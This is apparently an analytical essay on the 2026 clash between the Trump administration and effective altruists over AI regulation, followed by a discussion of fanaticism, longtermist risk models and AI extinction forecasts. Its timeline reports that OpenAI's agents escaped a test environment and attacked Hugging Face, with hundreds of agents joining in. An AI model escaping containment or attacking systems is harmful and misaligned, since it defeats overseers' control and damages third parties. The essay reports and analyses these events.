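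Sacks gave the accusation its best-known form. He argues that groups close to effective altruism make up a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that promotes strict regulation and would handicap the United States. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex and implies that people are making a living from fear. A large network of funders and policy groups does exist, but the phrase does not establish whether its members are wrong about the danger. According to Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Sacks also regards attempts to stop the technology as futile, like ordering the tides to stop. He had left his formal post by April 2026 but continued to advise Trump.

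### From a contract dispute to a White House memo

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic started with a contract, which Dean Ball discussed with Mounk in early March 2026. Ball had been the main White House drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, so he had no obvious reason to take Anthropic's side. He said the Biden administration had agreed in June 2024 to limits on how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, and that Trump's officials had kept nearly the same limits when they expanded the deal in July 2025. That autumn Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, decided the limits were too strict.

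Anthropic gave way on some points, but it would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that find, track and kill people without human involvement. Ball thought mass surveillance was a serious worry even if officials obeyed the law. Officials can already buy commercial data about citizens and analyse it without a warrant. In the past, the cost of analysts limited how many people they could follow, but AI agents could make it almost free to follow everyone.

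The Pentagon ended the contract and declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a designation that officials usually keep for companies such as China's Huawei. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accusing effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". But someone who had never heard of effective altruism could object to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and many civil liberties groups do.

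The events that made the label famous began in July:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **23 July:** Congressman Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack. In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent, and now he had an example.
- **28 July:** About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies called on the government to slow the automation of AI development, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.
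- **26 August:** METR, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined in.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and warned that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
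- **12 September:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked companies and governments to coordinate on limiting the speed of AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

Trump rejected the warnings at once. On 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). By the next day the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Hegseth called it "defective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to make effective altruists the enemy.

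In the last full week of September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Yáñez-Richards, citing the American news site Axios, reported that it described the movement as alarmist, globalist, cult-like and contrary to the administration's economic and nationalist programme. AFP reported that it also accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The memo was for internal use, so it shows how officials wanted to talk about the movement, but it did not change any law.

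Forlini plausibly suggests that Trump's officials target effective altruists because attacking a small group with unusual views is easier than telling the majority of Americans who worry about AI that they are wrong. The officials fear that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies. Effective altruists are also easy to present as an out-of-touch elite, because about 70% place themselves on the left and the typical member is a highly educated white man in his early thirties.

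### Was there a coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims that effective altruists had planned the events of July to September as an effort to win public support for a slowdown. It documents many connections between the people involved:

- Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the employees' letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and has worked for a funder that received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.
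- Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which Jaan Tallinn helped to set up.
- The three authors of the August investigation had worked for organisations close to the movement, or belonged to it themselves.
- Anthropic was among the largest campaign contributors of the two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July.
- The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of a lawyer at Encode and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about dangerous AI.

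The last item is the best evidence of planning. Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper in advance, and he may well have told a few allies when to expect the post. People who resign in protest often do this so that others notice. It shows that somebody prepared the publicity for one resignation, but not that the same people planned the letter, the investigation or Amodei's essay.

The other connections are much weaker evidence, because we would expect to find them even without any coordination. Anyone who has worked on AI safety for long has probably dealt with effective altruists. Suppose that 80% of such specialists have a tie to them. The chance that a given investigator has a tie would then be 80% if METR simply chose competent people, and might be close to 100% if effective altruists secretly chose the investigators. Finding a tie therefore multiplies the odds of a conspiracy, relative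 to the innocent explanation, by only about 1.25. Finding more ties adds little, since they all have the same explanation.

The Stanford Review's method would also implicate its own side. Peter Thiel founded the newspaper and co-founded the software company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, helped fund the main political group opposing strict AI rules, and Palantir's technology chief has compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. These men's shared interests and opinions are enough to explain why they act alike.

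Parts of the sequence do not fit well with a secret plan by effective altruists. The incident that started it came from OpenAI's own agents. Two directors with ties to the movement helped dismiss Altman in 2023, yet he endorsed Amodei's essay. Some of the newspaper's descriptions are also imprecise. It counts a fellowship or job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, as a tie to effective altruism, and it treats a researcher's past romantic relationship as relevant.

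It is also hard to say whether Amodei counts as an effective altruist. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge as a student in 2010, and at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, executives and investors have signed it too, according to madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Yet Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as one, and AFP says he now keeps his distance from the movement.

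DataRepublican, a conservative writer who maps the funding of non-profits, describes how X users began to suspect a campaign soon after Coxon's post. One traced funding to METR, and others kept finding effective altruists. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists would accept almost any means of stopping AI because they calculate that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. That would give them a motive if they all reasoned this way, but Rethink Priorities found in a survey that they were divided over strong longtermism. Even a shared motive would not show that they had coordinated in secret.

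The evidence does support the milder claim that groups which had wanted a slowdown for years saw an opportunity in July and used it. They helped employees organise a letter, spoke to reporters and lobbied Congress, partly in public and under their own names. Voters have good reason to want to know who paid for this work. But political campaigns of every kind do the same after a disaster, and the Stanford Review itself concedes that the proposals might reduce existential risk.

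### What the right objects to, and the replies

The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China could gain the lead in a technology that will affect both military power and economic growth. Peter Singer's reply of 20 October, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), does not really answer this. He argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people want, and that the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have proved them right. This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but a country that does so can still fear falling behind.

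Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, comes closer to answering the objection. He wants Congress to strengthen the controls on chip sales to China and to make AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft. He thinks tighter controls would also give the United States a stronger position if it ever negotiated a treaty. Someone who wanted China to win would be unlikely to ask for these measures. But they don't resolve the hardest part of the objection, because a slowdown would need some way to verify what Chinese developers were doing.

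A second complaint is that nobody elected these people. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, wrote that AI safety resembles Marxism-Leninism because a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of humanity's future and wants to restrict everyone else for their own good. DataRepublican makes a related point, using the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase "the pretense of knowledge", and adds that Christians should leave the future to God. *Investigation*, from the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, objects to how the movement recruits. It describes organisations that pay recent graduates to work on campus, win students over and steer them towards jobs, including posts in government bodies overseeing AI.

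Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism thinks people sometimes misunderstand the movement because its ideas are "just strange enough". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP it is good that the movement has no leader. This makes it misleading to picture the movement as a disciplined party, but a leaderless movement can still concentrate power if a few members are very rich. The madata.gr article cites The Economist's estimate that a tenth of the wealth of three Anthropic co-founders would be about $6 billion.

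The Economist takes a position between the two sides in *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted. It calls the charge of fanaticism too crude, praises the movement's charitable work and says its members have a point about the risks of AI. But it shares the worry about power, because many effective altruists in Silicon Valley seem to believe that only they can be trusted with the technology. It also finds it ironic that they helped start OpenAI and Anthropic to keep AI in careful hands, but probably sped up its development by adding to the competition. Critics on the left have made much the same complaint about elite power, for different reasons.

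Conservatives also object that people owe more to their own families and country than to strangers. The economist Stephen Moore makes this case in Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), and adds that charity often fails or makes people dependent. His examples include forced sterilisation, spending on climate change and the ban on the insecticide DDT, none of which was an effective altruist project. Moore says the DDT ban abandoned malaria victims, but effective altruists have spent heavily on preventing malaria.

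The Economist makes the underlying objection better than Moore does. It observes that calculating the best outcome for everyone leaves little room for rules such as keeping promises and looking after your family. In practice, most effective altruists ask for much less than the theory implies. Someone who gives away a tenth of their income, as the pledge requires, can spend the rest on their children. The shrimp comparison comes from research in which Rethink Priorities estimated how much different animals can suffer or enjoy life. DataRepublican reports the result as 32 shrimp to one human, but fairly adds that the researchers did not mean it as a measure of absolute worth.

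Singer replies to the charge about families mainly by pointing to lives saved, which he contrasts with the deaths he attributes to Trump's cuts in foreign aid. In his newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he also asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can oppose effectiveness. Neither reply shows that we owe as much to strangers as to our relatives. But the objection has little force against AI safety, because a parent who believed that AI might kill their children within ten years would have a duty to their family to try to prevent it.

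### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

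| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The side that Sacks describes as a powerful complex therefore spent somewhat more than its main opponent. The totals are less certain than they look because reporters counted different committees and dates. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, CNBC put all such spending on federal candidates at about $78.5 million up to 20 October and found that about 74% of it had gone to primaries. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

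Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, lost his Democratic primary in Manhattan in June by 39% to 35%. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its midterm money supporting him, but the other side spent $8 million against him, which may have been enough to beat him. Other strong supporters of regulation did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House of Representatives.

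Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for The Intercept, found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. Complaints about hidden money apply to both sides of this dispute.

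Its larger bets mostly failed. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First's co-founder called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That goes too far, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A national swing toward Democrats explains the defeats of Republicans on both sides of the AI regulation dispute better than the candidates' views on AI do.

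The industry's clearest political setback may have come before the vote. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but hardly ever about effective altruism. Citing The Economist, Singer states that a majority of people who know the movement's principles support it, but he does not give the question, the percentage or the number of people who knew enough to answer. The wording matters because a pollster who describes the movement as using evidence to help others will get a more favorable answer than one who mentions shrimp welfare. The people who already know about the movement are also unlikely to resemble other voters. Singer's claim is some evidence that the attacks have not made the movement hated,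 but it does not show what most Americans think.

The polls on AI are better evidence about the policy dispute, although their wording affects the results. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In an October poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results are compatible, since many people may think the risk is moderate but not high. More respondents in the October poll saw a high risk of hacking (73%) and of job losses (65%).

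CNBC found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue. Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. He concludes that the two parties' voters feel roughly the same about AI. But they seem to agree more about rules than about the technology, since 63% of Democrats in the October poll called AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans.

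Effective altruists may not have persuaded the public, since most people who worry about losing their jobs or living near a data centre have probably never read MacAskill. We also cannot tell how the administration's campaign affected public opinion, because it began within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and within days of Coxon's resignation.

### Future generations or slower AI?

The quarrel in 2026 had very little to do with people in the far future. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and weapons. Lieu cited an attack on a company's computers, Coxon warned about the end of this decade, and Trump's reply was about China and whether the danger was real. Future generations came up mostly when opponents or journalists explained what effective altruists believe. In his column, Singer attributes Trump's hostility to the movement's concern about extinction, including the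 loss of all later generations, but every event Singer lists as a cause concerns a danger to people alive today.

Longtermism helped persuade donors to fund AI safety when few others would, and it may also shape what some effective altruists would sacrifice for a slowdown. But the public argument is about how fast companies should build AI, who should decide, and whether China would wait. On a podcast from a longtermist organisation, Wiblin argued for slowing down because companies need time to test their systems before they build machines that could hide dangerous aims. He expects the movement's public message after another serious incident to be "ban superintelligence".

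## Can very large future stakes mislead policymakers?

DataRepublican complains that effective altruists let a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else. This complaint long predates the disputes of 2026, and some longtermists share it. Other critics accept multiplying values by probabilities but dispute the numbers. They argue that the future may be much shorter than longtermists assume, that nobody can foresee a policy's distant effects, or that the probabilities of extinction are guesses.

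### Fanaticism

In decision theory, *fanaticism* means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain modest good. Anyone who ranks options by expected value alone will sometimes do this. Suppose a health minister can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. The project has the higher expected value if success would save more than 10¹⁸ people (a million trillion). If the chance were one in a trillion trillion, the threshold would be 10³⁰, and for any chance above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the project the better option by expected value. Longtermists often work with payoffs on this scale. For example, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population is 10²⁴.

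Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) gives a starker example. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that are sure to save one life or fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but success would create infinitely many blissful lives. A donor who maximizes expected value should choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

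A government that always chose the option with the highest expected value would be easy to exploit, because a lobbyist could win funding by describing a large enough payoff, however unlikely. In Bostrom's story *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

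One way to keep very large stakes from misleading policymakers is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. Many economists favour capping the value of an outcome, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing to it.

Wilkinson grants that fanaticism seems absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse. He distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

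He also repeats an argument of Beckstead's. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one stranger for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. They would presumably accept a very slightly lower chance again to save enough additional people. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after about 14 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every exchange must prefer this last gamble to saving the stranger, unless they deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To stop earlier, they must pick a point at which no number of people saved could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

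Wilkinson admits that some readers will be willing to reject one of the steps, so he adds arguments about consistency. Suppose an official would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some vast number, but would not give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving any number, however large. Multiplying all the payoffs in her first choice by 1,000 then reverses her decision, although the odds and the proportions are the same. She could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit for such a chance. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that she would not give up a trivial benefit at the higher one for any number of lives at the lower one.

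If value is capped, how much an extra life adds depends on how much value the world already contains, including in the past. This has the odd implication that an official might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing between two health policies today.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

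- *Recklessness*: people should give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- *Timidity*: people may pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Philosophers still disagree about how much these arguments prove. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that the general principles behind two of them conflict with fanaticism itself, so supporters must restrict the principles to keep the conclusion. Wilkinson has since defended the argument about ancient Egypt in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

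A government isn't justified in choosing the reckless rule just because every available rule has some strange consequence. An official who ignores chances below one in a trillion will seldom face the pairs of gambles that make her look inconsistent, but she will often meet people who exaggerate what their project could achieve. Longtermists also don't have to be fanatics. According to Wilkinson, Beckstead, a longtermist, treated even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject a moral theory.

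### Is the risk from AI a tiny probability?

The usual reply is that nobody needs to be a fanatic to worry about AI. Price argues that the Pascal's mugging objection does not apply, because people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He proposes the slogan "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Even Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figure of 0.1% is 10,000 times higher than that limit.

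The comparison with flying has a weakness, because flights are repeated many times and humanity can go extinct only once. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so a regulator who dismissed a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious accident on each flight would see one every few months. The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a similar argument against expected value in general, which is that a person makes too few choices in one life for the gains and losses to even out. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so good and bad luck will even out across the world. That answer is weaker for extinction, since a single loss would leave nobody to benefit from later gains.

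The size of a policy's effect on the risk also matters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and a law would cut it by a tenth, to 4.5%. The law then has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and acting on odds like that is ordinary prudence. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a donor who gives $100 to AI safety lowers the risk by only one in a trillion. Fanaticism is therefore a more serious problem for small donors than for the legislature of a country with leading AI companies, provided that the law would have anything like the effect its supporters claim.

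### When high risk makes the future less valuable

Thorstad accepts expected value in *High risk, low reward* and gives future people full weight, yet he still concludes that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than longtermists think. His simplest model, which comes from Ord, assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity's chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, its chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance of surviving it, and adding up the results, gives the expected value of the future:

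v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100, the expected value of the future is only 0.8v/0.2 = 4v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1% a century, it is 999v.

Suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. In this model the gain is f × v. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the policy cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and the expected value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v. The gain is only a tenth of one century's value because survivors still face a 20% risk in every later century. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

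The gain from cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. If pessimists are right that the risk is high, each percentage point of reduction is worth less. Taking one point off a 2% risk adds half a century, while taking one off a 20% risk adds a twentieth of a century.

A tenth of a century's value is still an enormous benefit. If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1v is a billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's cost figure is $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 cut in existential risk. In the model, at a constant risk of 20%, that cut is worth about 500,000 lives, or $2,000 a life, which is still slightly better than their figure of $4,000 a life for bednets. But on their own smallest population estimate, AI safety was 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. The model removes that overwhelming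 advantage, though AI safety remains a reasonable cause.

Thorstad also checks whether more generous assumptions would restore that advantage, while keeping the risk at 20%. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the same policy gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5v. A policy that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would gain about 0.56v. Even a 90% cut in every future century, which no one knows how to achieve, would gain only 45v.

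### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that many civilisations might acquire the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its expected future, including this century, is worth 1,000v. The policy that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% makes that future two percentage points more likely, a gain of 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. This is 200 times what the same policy gains in the simple model.

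The table shows how this gain varies with the length of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards. The figures in the one-century column are calculated with Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
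| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, and making one century slightly safer barely improves those odds. Anyone who thinks that the risk is high now and that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable must therefore also assume that the dangerous period will be short and that the risk afterwards will be very low.

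One reason to expect extinction risk to fall is that humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a child does while growing up. Thorstad replies that Ord does not explain why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk enough. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has some reason to prevent extinction. If all countries acted as one, they would be protecting at most twenty times as many people, and Thorstad thinks longtermists need a much larger change.

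Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for a while but then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. Most people who fear extinction worry about new technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For instance, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety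 research reduces risk exponentially and fast, but had not checked.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI policy, that AI itself could end the time of perils. If developers built a safe superintelligent system, it might prevent wars, stop pandemics and keep anyone from building a dangerous rival. Surviving this one transition would then make all later centuries safer, and AI safety would deserve the special importance longtermists give it. But to keep risk near zero for thousands of centuries, the system would need lasting power over every government and laboratory that could cause a catastrophe. That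 power could easily become a permanent dictatorship, which longtermists also fear.

Nobody has good evidence for a constant risk either. A commenter in another Forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, thinks risk is unlikely to stay the same over very long periods and would like to see models in which it gradually declines. Longtermists can add that they do not need to be sure of the time of perils. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that risk later falls to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The policy's expected gain is then 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, 21 times the gain in the simple model.

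This is a good reply when the chance is 10%, but it becomes less convincing as the chance shrinks and the imagined future grows to compensate. If the later risk were one in a million per century, a 1% chance of that future would be enough to produce a gain of about 200v. A one-in-a-million chance of a still safer future could be worth even more, but a longtermist who argues from a chance that small is relying on fanaticism again.

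According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues in another paper that leading models exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. One mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Bostrom's calculation multiplied the value of a billion more years by a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in the risk of extinction. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about 1 in 540,000. A law that makes the next few decades safer does very little to reduce the risk over the ten million centuries that follow.

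### Cluelessness

All these models assume that people at least know which policies reduce the risk. The philosopher James Lenman questioned this kind of assumption in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Adolf Hitler will be among her descendants. An ordinary act, such as delaying a stranger for a minute, may also change who lives in every later generation, because it may change when the stranger has a child and therefore which child is born. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, Lenman argued, we almost never know whether we are acting rightly.

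Hilary Greaves gave a partial answer in *Cluelessness* (2016). Delaying a stranger might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so we can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out and decide on the effects we can foresee. Greaves thought this reasoning failed in many important cases, where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no way to weigh them. In her example, a charity that saves children from malaria also changes the size of the population, which may help or harm later generations through the economy, politics and the environment.

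AI policy has the same problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI might have made the company more careful, or it might have helped start a dangerous race. Chip controls may slow China's AI developers, or they may push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. Our uncertainty about these possibilities doesn't mean they cancel out.

Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that the problem is even worse if we admit we cannot give precise probabilities. He considers a decision rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. If the evidence is compatible with a policy doing anything from lowering the risk of extinction by two percentage points to raising it by one, the rule permits either adopting or rejecting the policy. Mogensen concluded that altruists who care about the whole future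 may not even be able to say that a malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children.

Greaves and MacAskill's best reply is that extinction is a persistent state, so preventing it has a more predictable long-term effect than most actions. This supports preventing extinction as a goal, but officials must still find a policy that makes extinction less likely, and well-meant policies can backfire. The argument also depends on humanity's future being good enough to be worth preserving.

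Another reply is that people who ignore the far future are just as ignorant of it. A minister who funds a hospital will change the distant future too, whether or not she thinks about it. But she can defend the hospital by saying she has a duty to the patients she can foresee, whatever happens in a million years. Strong longtermists cannot use that defence, because they believe far-future effects matter most. They can still favour steps that would show which policies work, such as testing models and recording incidents, although publishing dangerous results could help attackers.

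### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Experts disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI specialists, who tended either to regard AI as a tool that people can control and switch off or to expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

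The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Field concludes that the basic concepts of AI safety need to be explained better. But people who find the danger implausible may have less reason to read about it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship Field was affiliated with, so the percentages may not represent the whole profession.

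The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They think that a forecaster could justify a probability in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI:

- *From past cases.* Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of drivers, but no AI system has ever driven a species like ours to extinction.
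- *From a theory.* Nobody has a theory of how AI and human institutions will develop that compares with the laws of motion astronomers use for asteroids.
- *From the forecaster's judgement.* Some people are very good at predicting elections and wars, but this does not show that they can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. Checking that would take a great many similar events.

An argument set out in steps still requires judgement. Thorstad discusses a six-step argument by Joseph Carlsmith, which runs from the claim that people will be able to build powerful AI agents to the claim that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a probability of about 26%. At 60% per step, the probability is about 5%, and at 40% it is about 0.4%. Reasonable people could disagree this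 much about every step, and their final answers would differ by a factor of more than 60.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to try to narrow such disagreements. The tournament brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts had hardly converged after months of discussion.

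Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The institute's follow-up that year reported that superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had a similar problem. Their median date for AI that could outperform people at every task moved from around 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

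These errors are a reason to take short timelines more seriously and to give less weight to superforecasters' confidence about AI, but they do not show that the 3% estimate is closer to the truth. A person can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it will not kill everyone. The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and the extinction risk they had forecast.

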